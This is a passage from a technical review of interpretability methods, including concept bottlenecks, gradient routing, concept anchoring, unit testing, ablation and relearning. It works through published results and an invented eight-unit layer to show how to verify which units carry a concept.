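A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has a red breast", and then predicts the class from that list alone. Each unit in the list has a name from the start, and an expert can correct a wrong value before the model makes its final prediction. But someone has to label the concepts. The bird photographs that Chen and colleagues use come with labels for 112 concepts.

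They fix the order before training. The first concept is the one with the highest mutual information with the class $y$. Each later concept $c_i$ is the one that maximises

$$I(c_i;y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c_j\in S}I(c_i;c_j),$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises overlap. The network then learns to predict the concepts in this order, while separate linear classifiers on the first 8, 16, 24 and so on must each predict the class. The table shows accuracy for the birds and for LAD, a dataset with 256 concepts.

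| Concepts used | Birds | LAD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% |
| 128 (birds: all 112) | 73.2% | 94.6% |
| 256 | – | 97.9% |

On the bird dataset, 32 concepts are enough to reach almost the full accuracy, but on LAD it takes about half the concepts in its list. Correcting the first 16 bird concepts by hand raises accuracy to 88.7%, and correcting the first 32 raises it to 98.5%.

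The order here comes entirely from the ranking. With a random ranking and the same nested loss, the first 8 bird concepts gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 3%, compared with 34% for the original ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that a nested loss does not produce an order by itself. That holds for their model because concept labels fix what each unit means, so the loss can't move an informative concept to the front as it can in nested dropout.

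The penalty for overlap is also weak, because it is an average over the concepts already chosen. If the species determines every concept and 16 have been chosen, a new concept can be an exact copy of one of them. If it is unrelated to the other 15, it loses only a sixteenth of its score. Six of the first 17 concepts in the published bird ranking are the colour orange on different parts of the body.

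Some of the names in that ranking are probably wrong. A spatulate (spoon-shaped) bill comes sixth, with a relevance of 0.676. Relevance can't exceed the entropy of the concept, so at least 41% of the birds would need to have spoon-shaped bills. The most likely explanation is an indexing error that attached names to the wrong columns. If the error is only in the printed table, it doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but an expert who relied on these names would correct the wrong units.

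A third dataset, of faces, has a more serious problem. The model predicts whether a face is labelled "attractive", and "Attractive" is also the first concept in the published list of 40. If the model used this list, the expert's first correction would give it the answer, which would explain why accuracy was nearly perfect after three corrections.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the expected number of corrections grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Their theorem gives this result if the probability of having to go one level deeper falls as fast as the prefixes grow, so it would have to halve at each level when prefixes double in length. The rate they fitted to the bird data is 0.96, and the fit explains less than half of the variation. If that rate applies per doubling, the theorem implies that the expected number of corrections grows as $K^{0.95}$ for $K$ concepts,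 which is almost linear. If it applies to single concepts instead, the average is about 26 corrections out of 112. That would save an expert a lot of work, but one dataset can't show how the number of corrections grows with the number of concepts.

### Keeping concepts in order of discovery

*AnyBottle* needs no concept labels. It starts from a frozen network, a sparse autoencoder trained on that network's activations, and a teacher, which is an unrestricted classifier on the same frozen features. It then chooses latents one at a time.

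1. Fit the teacher's outputs by least squares from the latents chosen so far. The residual is what they fail to explain.
2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals and find the parts that influence the teacher but not the current concept-based classifier.
3. Make a shortlist of latents that are strongly active on those parts.
4. Add the latent that best matches the residual, retrain the classifier, and repeat until the gap to the teacher closes or progress stops.

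This handles duplicates better than the ranking by relevance and overlap. A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every latent already in the fit, so an exact copy of a chosen latent scores zero, no matter how many latents have been chosen.

The method first retrains the classifier on the finished list using nested dropout. An automated agent then tests what each concept responds to and names it, and the paper recommends that a person check the names. The method therefore fixes a concept's position before identifying its meaning, and an analyst who needs a particular concept may find that it isn't on the list.

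| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy relative to teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94 | −0.2 |
| PubMed-20k (medical abstracts) | 100 | 0.0 |

On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, at most 27 concepts were enough to reach 90% of the full accuracy. On the skin lesions, reaching that level took 135 concepts, and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. On AG News, the classifier needed about 63 of its 94 concepts to reach 90%, and one more took it to 95%. The concepts discovered first are therefore not always the most important. One reason may be that the selection reduces squared error against the teacher's outputs, which is not the same as increasing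 accuracy.

The number of concepts the classifier needs before it is confident enough to stop varies by image. In the published examples, it passed 90% confidence after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. The quality of the final classifier is also limited by that of the teacher it copies. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as a background that often appears with one class, the selection will favor a concept that reproduces the shortcut.

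### Choosing which examples update which units

A bottleneck restricts what the classifier can read. Gradient routing leaves the network's computation alone and restricts learning instead. For each training example, the researcher supplies a mask $m_j$ for each unit $j$, usually 0 or 1, and replaces the unit's activation $h_j$ with

$$m_jh_j+(1-m_j)\,\operatorname{stop}(h_j).$$

The stop function returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients. The sum always equals $h_j$, so the mask doesn't change the output. But if $m_j=0$, the error on this example can't pass back through unit $j$ to change the weights that produce its activation.

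Cloud and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits with a code of 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 updated the top half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 updated the bottom half. Penalties kept the code small and discouraged correlations between the halves. To see what each half held, the researchers trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from that half alone. From the bottom half, the average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for digits 0 to 4, which the decoder reconstructed as almost identical blurs. They could also split the code into ten parts, one per digit.

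The same approach separated two groups of 50 classes in an image classifier, but accuracy fell significantly. Cloud and colleagues attribute the drop to the routing, not the penalties. They also suspect that giving each of many concepts its own part of the network would lead to a high training loss.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, the concept "California" was assigned to the first coordinate of the residual stream. During training, wherever the next word was "California", only this coordinate passed gradients back in layers 6 to 18. After training, of all the words in the vocabulary, three forms of "California" had the output directions closest to this coordinate, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. Adding a constant to the coordinate made the model write about California.

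The labels in this experiment are easy to produce because a word search finds them. The experiment also shows that training can give a meaning to one coordinate of the residual stream, which in principle has no privileged basis. But the coordinate represents something broader than the concept the researchers chose, and removing it would probably affect how the model handles other US states too. The steering examples don't show whether the model could still produce "California" without that coordinate.

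To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then set those units to zero. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the model was using the units for much more than virology. After 32 training steps on ordinary text and a short retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

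The typical probability the model gives the correct next word ended up about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the test barely changed the gap, so the loss was not limited to those words. The difference is real, but a 17% drop is far from removing all of the model's knowledge of virology.

Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it could walk to a diamond or to a ghost, and they wanted it to walk only to the diamond. Its policy network had two modules. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they let that episode update only the matching module. Otherwise, training proceeded normally. Using the diamond module alone gave better results than the baselines even when only 1% of squares were observable. With 5%, it did about as well as the baselines did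 with six times as much observation. This is one of the few cases where a behaviour, not just a concept, is assigned to a chosen module. The method depends on the agent still acting sensibly when one module is switched off, which the researchers say is not generally true.

### Pulling a concept onto a chosen direction

Fraser and Wielopolski act on the activations directly. They trained autoencoders on colours, representing each colour as a code $z$ of four or five numbers scaled to length 1. The researcher picks a direction $v$ for a concept, here the first coordinate for red, and adds the penalty $1-z\cdot v$ on examples labelled red. The penalty is zero when the code points exactly along $v$. A further term pushes all codes apart.

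Each training run used about 83 red labels among 96,064 examples, or 0.09%. The labels are less rare than this share suggests, because the examples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours. Pure red appears about 188 times and has a label in 8% of those cases, or about 15 times. A concept in a language model takes many more forms than red does on this grid, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect it might need a larger share of labels.

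Suppression removes red by subtracting its component from the code while the network runs, and weight ablation removes it permanently by zeroing the weights into and out of the first coordinate. The table gives the increase in squared error after each removal. Before removal, the error was 0.00 for all the colours in the table.

| Training | Removal | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey and white |
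|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction only | Weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Attraction and repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction and repulsion | Weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When training used attraction alone, weight ablation destroyed cyan as well as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, so the network had probably placed it at −1 on the coordinate where red is at +1. Zeroing that coordinate removes both. Suppression spared cyan, most likely because the detailed version of the formula acts only on codes with a positive red component. Attraction alone therefore doesn't reserve a unit for one concept. The repulsion terms reserve the red coordinate by penalising every example for using it, while the labels pull red back onto it.

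The table shows the best models from 60 training runs per design. Across all the runs with repulsion, similarity to red explained an average of 86% of the variation in error after weight ablation, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so some runs were much less selective. The researchers found no fixed settings for the penalty strengths that worked well, so they had to change the strengths during training, following schedules they tuned by hand.

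### Sparse connections instead of an assigned place

Researchers can also make a network easier to search without labeling concepts or choosing which units represent them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The analyst picks a simple task, such as closing a string of code with the right kind of quotation mark, and removes units until only those needed for the task remain. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

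The units have no meaningful order, and the analyst has to run a new search for each task. But the search can find steps that nobody thought to label, whereas routing and anchoring can only place concepts that someone chose in advance. A sparse model is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the paper says that keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

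### Whether the concept also forms elsewhere

In a concept bottleneck, the classifier sees only the units assigned to the listed concepts, so it can't use a copy of a concept stored elsewhere. A unit can still carry information beyond its assigned concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the unit for "black wings" has the value 2 for crows and 3 for ravens. Both values mean the wings are black, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart.

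Chen and colleagues checked for leakage in two ways. Their model predicts the first 8 bird concepts with 92% accuracy and all 112 with 96%, but this only shows that the values fall on the right side of the threshold. They also trained the concept predictor first and kept the classifiers' errors from changing it. With 16 concepts, accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 63.2% when everything trained together. So short prefixes can be accurate without the classifiers distorting the concepts, and this training order is probably the better choice for short prefixes. Chen and colleagues call this version free of leakage, but that claim is too strong, because a predictor trained only on concept labels could still reveal the species through the size of its values, for example by giving crows a 2 and ravens a 3 for the same concept.

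*AnyBottle* reports a better test, which replaces each value with a plain yes or no. With yes-or-no concepts, its model needed 90 concepts instead of 34 on Imagenette and 335 instead of 166 on Flowers-102 to reach similar accuracy. The graded values evidently carry useful extra information, some of which may be legitimate, such as how strongly a concept is present.

The digit experiment tests the objection directly for gradient routing. The table shows the error of a new decoder that receives only the bottom half of the code, which was meant for digits 5 to 9.

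| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Routing only, a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row shows why routing alone is not enough. An autoencoder that never saw the digits 0 to 4 still encodes them well, because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing controls which examples train a unit, but it doesn't limit what the unit can represent. In the fourth row, the bottom half encodes the unwanted digits almost perfectly. With routing and one shared main decoder but no penalties, the error was 0.32 for both groups, so the bottom half was of little use for either. The clean split required penalties that push out information not needed to encode the assigned digits. Even then, Cloud and colleagues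 found that most other settings gave a less striking separation.

A concept can also end up outside its assigned units when labels are incomplete, because unlabelled examples update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues argue that the routed units often learn the concept from these examples too, an effect they call absorption. Once the routed units have learned the concept, they reduce the error on unlabelled examples, which weakens the training signal for other units to learn it. This effect is unrelated to feature absorption in sparse autoencoders.

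A simple model shows when this could work. It has two units that can both supply a concept. Labelled examples update only unit 1, and unlabelled examples update both. If each unit has one adjustable weight, unit 1 learns only slightly faster than unit 2 when labels are rare. If each unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight, both small at first, each weight grows in proportion to the other, so growth compounds and unit 1's small lead becomes large. The table gives the share of the concept that unit 1 supplies after training, if each unit starts by supplying 0.01% of it.

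| Examples labelled | One weight per unit | Two weights per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% |

So absorption is plausible in deep networks, but it can leave a substantial part of the concept elsewhere when labels are rare.

Their experiment with children's stories supports the idea. They added units to a model with 28 million parameters, routed words from stories about forests and trees to those units, and deleted the units after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, the deletion raised the loss on forest stories more than retraining the model without the labelled stories did. Deleting the added units from a model trained without routing had almost no effect. However, the more data they routed, the worse the model performed on other stories.

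The routing also lowered the original units' learning rate on the routed words, sometimes below zero, which could have taught those units to avoid the words without removing any knowledge. Cloud and colleagues checked this by comparing their model with one that had never trained on forest stories. Their model did worse than that one on the forest-story words they had not routed and better on the routed ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the units had only learned to avoid the routed words. They describe the measurements as preliminary.

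Fraser and Wielopolski removed a concept most cleanly, but their test of whether any of it remains is weaker. After weight ablation, the error on red was 0.34, about what a randomly chosen colour would give, so the existing decoder can no longer produce red. The other coordinates might still distinguish red inputs from the rest, and the researchers note that the encoder may give unusually small values for a removed colour before scaling. Training a new decoder on the ablated code, as Cloud and colleagues did for each half of the digit code, would show whether the code still distinguishes red.

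## Testing whether the units found carry the concept

A search can suggest which units hold a concept, but showing that the network uses them requires further tests. An analyst can run them in the following order.

1. Draw the prefix curve on held-out data.
2. Compare it with curves for shuffled units and for the layer's principal components, and with a probe on all units.
3. Repeat with networks trained from other seeds.
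4. Ablate the candidate units, and measure both the concept and unrelated abilities.
5. Run interchange interventions.
6. Retrain the ablated network briefly and look again.

Fitting the readers, choosing the units and judging them each need separate data. Otherwise a unit that fits the first sample by luck will pass the later tests too.

### An invented layer of eight units

The layer below is invented, so every result can be calculated exactly. It belongs to a small language model that was trained with nested dropout and chooses a closing punctuation mark, a verb tense and a verb number. The analyst wants to locate the concept "the subject is plural".

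| Unit | Activation | What later layers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n$ | Punctuation, and verb number (subtracted from unit 3) |
| 2 | $t$ | Verb tense |
| 3 | $n+c$ | Verb number |
| 5 | $c$ | Nothing |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 | Unrelated values of +1 or −1 | Other tasks |

Here $n$ is +3 for a question and −3 for a statement, $t$ is +2 for past and −2 for present, and $c$ is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The two values of each variable are equally likely, and the variables are independent. The model's verb form depends on the sign of unit 3 minus unit 1, which equals $c$. The analyst can run and edit the network but doesn't know what is in the table.

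### The prefix curve and its baselines

For each prefix, the analyst fits a linear classifier for $c$ and measures its accuracy on new sentences.

| Units or components kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in order | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled units, average | 59% | 69% | 78% | 86% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Principal components | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

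The curve jumps at unit 3, so the first decision is to treat units 1 to 3 as candidates.

Shuffling the units tests whether their order matters, as in Kim and Joe's controls for embeddings. Three shuffled units average only 78%, but 26 of the 56 possible sets of three reach 100%, as the first three units do in their original order. That result could therefore easily be luck, and it doesn't show that training moved the concept forward. The share of shuffles that do at least as well is more informative than their average.

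The principal components reach 100% at the same length, so the ordered units have no advantage here either. PCA does this well only because of the idle copy in unit 5. Without that copy, the component that separates singular from plural would have the lowest variance in the layer and come last.

A probe on all eight units also scores 100%, so the curve has reached its ceiling. If this probe had scored 50%, the analyst would have tried a nonlinear reader or stopped. But the probe's weights are misleading. With a very small L2 penalty, a least-squares probe gives unit 5 a weight of 2/3 and units 1 and 3 weights of −1/3 and 1/3. Ranking the units by weight would put unit 5 first, even though it is the one unit the network never uses.

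### How a prefix curve misleads

A jump in accuracy at unit $b$ shows what that unit adds to the earlier ones, which may differ from what it holds alone. Unit 3, for example, gives only 75% accuracy by itself. To find which earlier units it depends on, the analyst can drop each unit from the prefix in turn. Accuracy stays at 100% without unit 2, but falls to 75% without unit 1 and to 50% without unit 3. This narrows the candidates to units 1 and 3.

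In an extreme case, no single unit carries any information about the concept. Suppose a concept is the product of two independent units, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A classifier that can multiply them is 50% accurate with either unit alone and 100% accurate with both. Logistic regression stays at chance even with both units, so a flat accuracy curve from a linear classifier doesn't show that a concept is absent.

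The curve also can't reveal copies in later units once it has reached its ceiling. In the invented layer, the curve is flat from unit 3 on, but a probe on units 4 to 8 alone scores 100%. Testing those units one at a time identifies unit 5 as a second candidate.

A rare concept may appear late in the ordering or not at all, because it hardly affects the training loss. If a concept appears in one input in 1,000 and changes an activation by 10 when present, it contributes a variance of about 0.1. A common property with values of +1 and −1 contributes ten times as much. A nested autoencoder would put the common property first and might run out of units before representing the rare concept.

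Rare concepts also make some scores useless for drawing the curve. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 contain the concept, and a unit is active on those 10 and on 90 others. Its accuracy is 99.1%, and its AUC, the probability that it ranks an input with the concept above one without it, is over 0.99. But its F1 score is only 0.18, because nine out of ten inputs that activate it don't contain the concept.

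Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for judging what a unit represents. In one test they randomly removed half of a concept's labels, and in another they added extra labels. Each time, they checked whether the score fell. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. AUC and the difference of means were among those that failed.

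### Repeating over seeds

Suppose the analyst trains four more networks from new seeds, and the jump comes at units 3, 4, 3 and 7. The analyst then reports that number becomes readable within four units in four of five runs, and notes the exception. The extra runs help show whether the training method places this concept early. They don't change what unit 3 does in the first network, and the analyst can't assume that unit 3 in another network corresponds to it without first matching units by content, as with the Ordered SAEs.

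### False hits among thousands of units

The analyst could check eight units by hand, but language models have thousands in a layer. The expected number of false hits is the number of tests times the significance level, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. At a 5% level, 4,096 units unrelated to the concept would produce about 205 hits. Even the most strongly correlated unit may be a false hit. With 1,000 examples, the strongest of 4,096 independent, unrelated units would typically have a correlation of about 0.12 with the concept, which would drop to around zero on new examples.

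The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the probability of even one false hit, called the family-wise error rate. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses the correction when searching for single interpretable neurons in models of tabular data. With 4,096 units, an effect must be about 4.4 times its standard error to count as significant, compared with about 2 for a single test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false hits among all hits, which is usually enough for a list of candidates for further testing.

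Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the share of false hits with "knockoffs", artificial variables that copy the correlations between latents but add no information about the label. A latent counts as a hit if a classifier given both the latents and their knockoffs relies much more on the original than on its knockoff. With a target of at most 10% false hits, 129 of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M counted as hits for the sentiment of film reviews.

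The method limits false hits but not misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents carry no signal about sentiment. A classifier with an L1 penalty may ignore a latent whose content another latent already supplies. The limit on false hits also assumes that the knockoffs match the latents' distribution, but these knockoffs come from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are often zero.

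With an ordered layer, the correction for multiple tests can be less strict. If the analyst tests the units in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 5% level. In the invented layer, however, testing would stop at unit 1, which carries no information about number, so the method suits only concepts carried by the first units.

### Testing clusters from the top down

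Correlated units are harder to test, because two near-copies can each look redundant given the other. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, which deals with this by testing clusters of units before single ones.

1. On one sample, group units with strongly correlated scores into a tree. The root is the whole layer and the leaves are single units.
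2. On a separate sample, test whether the root carries information about the target.
3. If a cluster passes, test its two branches. Otherwise, go no further down that branch.

For a cluster $C$ in a layer of $M$ units, the p-value $p$ must satisfy

$$p\,\frac{M}{|C|}\le 0.05.$$

With eight units, the limit is 5% for the whole layer, 2.5% for four units, 1.25% for a pair and 0.625% for one. The limit for a single unit is the same as under Bonferroni, but the procedure can still report a cluster when it can't separate the units inside it. The probability of any false hit in the whole tree is at most 5%, provided each test is valid.

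Each test checks whether the cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer does not. It predicts the target and the cluster's scores from the remaining units, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The scores can be activations, which show what a unit encodes, or relevance scores, which trace how much of the network's output passes through the unit.

In a simulation with 32 units, the false-hit rate stayed close to 5% throughout, and in the basic setup the procedure found nearly all the informative units and clusters once it had 2,000 samples. It found informative units whether or not the network used them when applied to activations, but only those the network used when applied to relevance scores. Choosing the units with the largest average scores led to at least one wrong choice in almost every run. When pairs of units had a correlation of 0.9,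 CUTTIE found a cluster within almost every pair even with 200 samples, while testing units separately required 2,000 samples.

CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units in a network that predicts DNA activity in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos. Many of the selected units matched DNA patterns with known roles in the corresponding cell types. This is encouraging, but the error control covers only the selection of units, not the matching.

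In the invented layer, CUTTIE would find no single unit, because unit 5 adds nothing to units 1 and 3 together, and they add nothing to unit 5. Only a cluster containing both unit 3 and unit 5 can pass. Since units 1 and 5 are uncorrelated, the tree may not join them until the top, and CUTTIE could then report only that the concept is somewhere in the layer, which is correct but of little help. CUTTIE works best when the copies resemble each other unit by unit.

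### Ablating the units and measuring everything else

The fourth step sets the candidates to their mean, which is zero in the invented layer, and measures all three abilities.

| Units ablated | Verb number | Tense | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 (control) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We drop unit 5 as an explanation of how the network chooses verbs, and keep units 1 and 3. Both are necessary for grammatical number, but unit 1 also determines punctuation.

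Ablating unit 3 affects only number, but that is not enough to call it the number unit. With unit 3 set to zero, the model computes $-n$ and gives every question a singular verb and every statement a plural one. Because the ablation leaves nothing to cancel $n$, number would fail even if unit 3 held only part of the concept.

Measuring other abilities can overturn a conclusion, as Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) show in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. To find neurons that matter for questions about a particular culture, they chose neurons using half of a set of questions about images and tested them on the other half. Each ablation removed 1% of the MLP neurons in the language part of the model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

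| Model and selection method | Target culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, margin over the next culture | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, low entropy across cultures | −4.43 | −4.44 |

Removing the neurons found by the second method hurts performance on every other culture as much as on the target culture. Testing only the target culture would not have shown this, and both methods would seem to have found culture neurons. A random control would not have shown it either, because removing random neurons lowered scores by only 0.19 points in Qwen and 0.50 in LLaVA.

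*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a label based on a latent's activations holds up when the latent is removed. The experiment labelled each SAE latent in two small Pythia models with the next word most over-represented when the latent was active. It then removed each latent's contribution on separate text. A latent passed if this raised the loss on its word, and raised it significantly more than the loss elsewhere. Of 405 latents strongly associated with their word, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. A strong association is therefore evidence of a causal effect, but more than half of these labels are wrong or incomplete as causal claims, unless the ablation test misses many real effects.

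Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) ran a particularly well-controlled ablation on a Sudoku-solving network. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, they trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They searched the last MLP layer for neurons that are active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and found 91, with one or two for each of the 81 cells.

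They tested this on 1,000 new boards with two such cells each. They set one cell's neurons to their mean activations and compared the effect on both cells in the same run.

| Cell | Change in the correct digit's logit |
|---|---|
| The cell whose neurons they ablated | −11.4 |
| The other cell | +0.66 |

A logit is the score a model gives an option before turning the scores into probabilities. The probability of the correct placement fell by 0.59 for the ablated cell. The other cell is a good control because it needs the same kind of deduction on the same board, so general damage to the network would have affected it too.

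Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell about equally, and the correct digit was already ahead before this layer in 98.8% of cases. The neurons therefore represent that the cell is ready to fill, while earlier layers determine which digit goes there.

Another of their tests has weaker controls. They edited the directions that represent whether a digit is already in a row, column or box, and the score of the network's preferred move fell by up to 25. Editing the earliest layers also lowered the score by 9 to 15, although they conclude from another test that the network has not yet formed its stable representation there. Making the same edit along random directions would have shown how much of the drop is specific to these directions.

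### Swapping the concept between inputs

In the fifth step, the analyst pairs sentences that differ in grammatical number and copies parts of the layer's activations from one sentence (the source) into the other (the base). The number should then match the source, while the punctuation should still match the base.

| Copied from the source | Number follows the source | Punctuation unchanged |
|---|---|---|
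| Unit 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Unit 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Units 1 and 3 | 100% | 50% |
| Only the difference, unit 3 minus unit 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the analyst leaves unit 1 alone and changes unit 3 until the difference between the two units matches the difference in the source. Every activation produced this way also occurs naturally. The analyst has chosen to locate number in that difference rather than in either unit alone. In a real layer, the right combination is rarely this easy to guess, but DAS can search for it.

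Pairs with the same number would have inflated these scores, since the output would match the source even without a swap. For pairs whose numbers differ, the score without a swap is 0%.

The correct edit to unit 3 depends on the current value of unit 1, so no fixed value of unit 3 means "plural". In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe the same problem with two binary variables. They replace the first variable with a new one that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Setting the original first variable to 0 then requires copying the second variable's value into the new variable, so no single constant works in every case.

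Mixing coordinates within a block provably never changes the effect of interventions on the whole block, provided the analyst updates the mapping from blocks to concepts. Mixing coordinates across blocks can break that mapping. When training orders only groups of units, intervening on a whole group is therefore safer than intervening on one unit. But this can still be too coarse. In the swap of units 1 and 3, for example, the pair also carries punctuation.

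### Retraining and looking again

Even after a successful ablation, a network can quickly relearn the concept if it is retrained. Lo, Cohen and Barez showed this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They trained small language models to label names in text, ranked the neurons by how differently they respond to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task.

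| Model and neurons removed | F1 before | After removal | After two epochs of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 |

After retraining, the place-name neurons in DistilBERT were more concentrated in earlier layers than before. The neurons that came to represent the concept tended to be ones that had responded to similar words, although Lo and colleagues warn that this link is loose.

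The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of where the concept is located. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, which suggests that the ranking missed the neurons most important to the model. The retraining data also included thousands of labelled place names, so the recovery shows that the remaining neurons can learn the concept again, but not that they already held it.

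Later work has looked at recovery without such labels. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models trained to forget some content tend to recover it when fine-tuned on other, harmless data. The baseline is a model retrained from scratch without that content, which ideally recovers nothing. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), one cause is that some neurons learn to suppress knowledge that the network still has. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares the weight changes during recovery with those made by the erasure. Recovery consisted almost entirely of reversing the erasure, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the erased concept. These studies cover several ways of making a network forget, so their results may not carry over exactly to zeroing units.

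In the last step for the invented layer, the analyst keeps unit 3 at zero, freezes this layer and all earlier ones, and briefly trains the later layers on ordinary text. Accuracy on verb number rises from 50% back to 100% because the later layers learn to use unit 5. When the analyst keeps both units 3 and 5 at zero and repeats the training, accuracy stays at 50%. Without the freezing, earlier layers could recompute grammatical number from the words and store it in another unit.

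Which units count as carrying the concept depends on the analyst's purpose. To explain how the network chooses its verbs, the analyst should name the difference between units 3 and 1. To remove grammatical number from the layer, the analyst must also remove unit 5, even though ablating it changed nothing.
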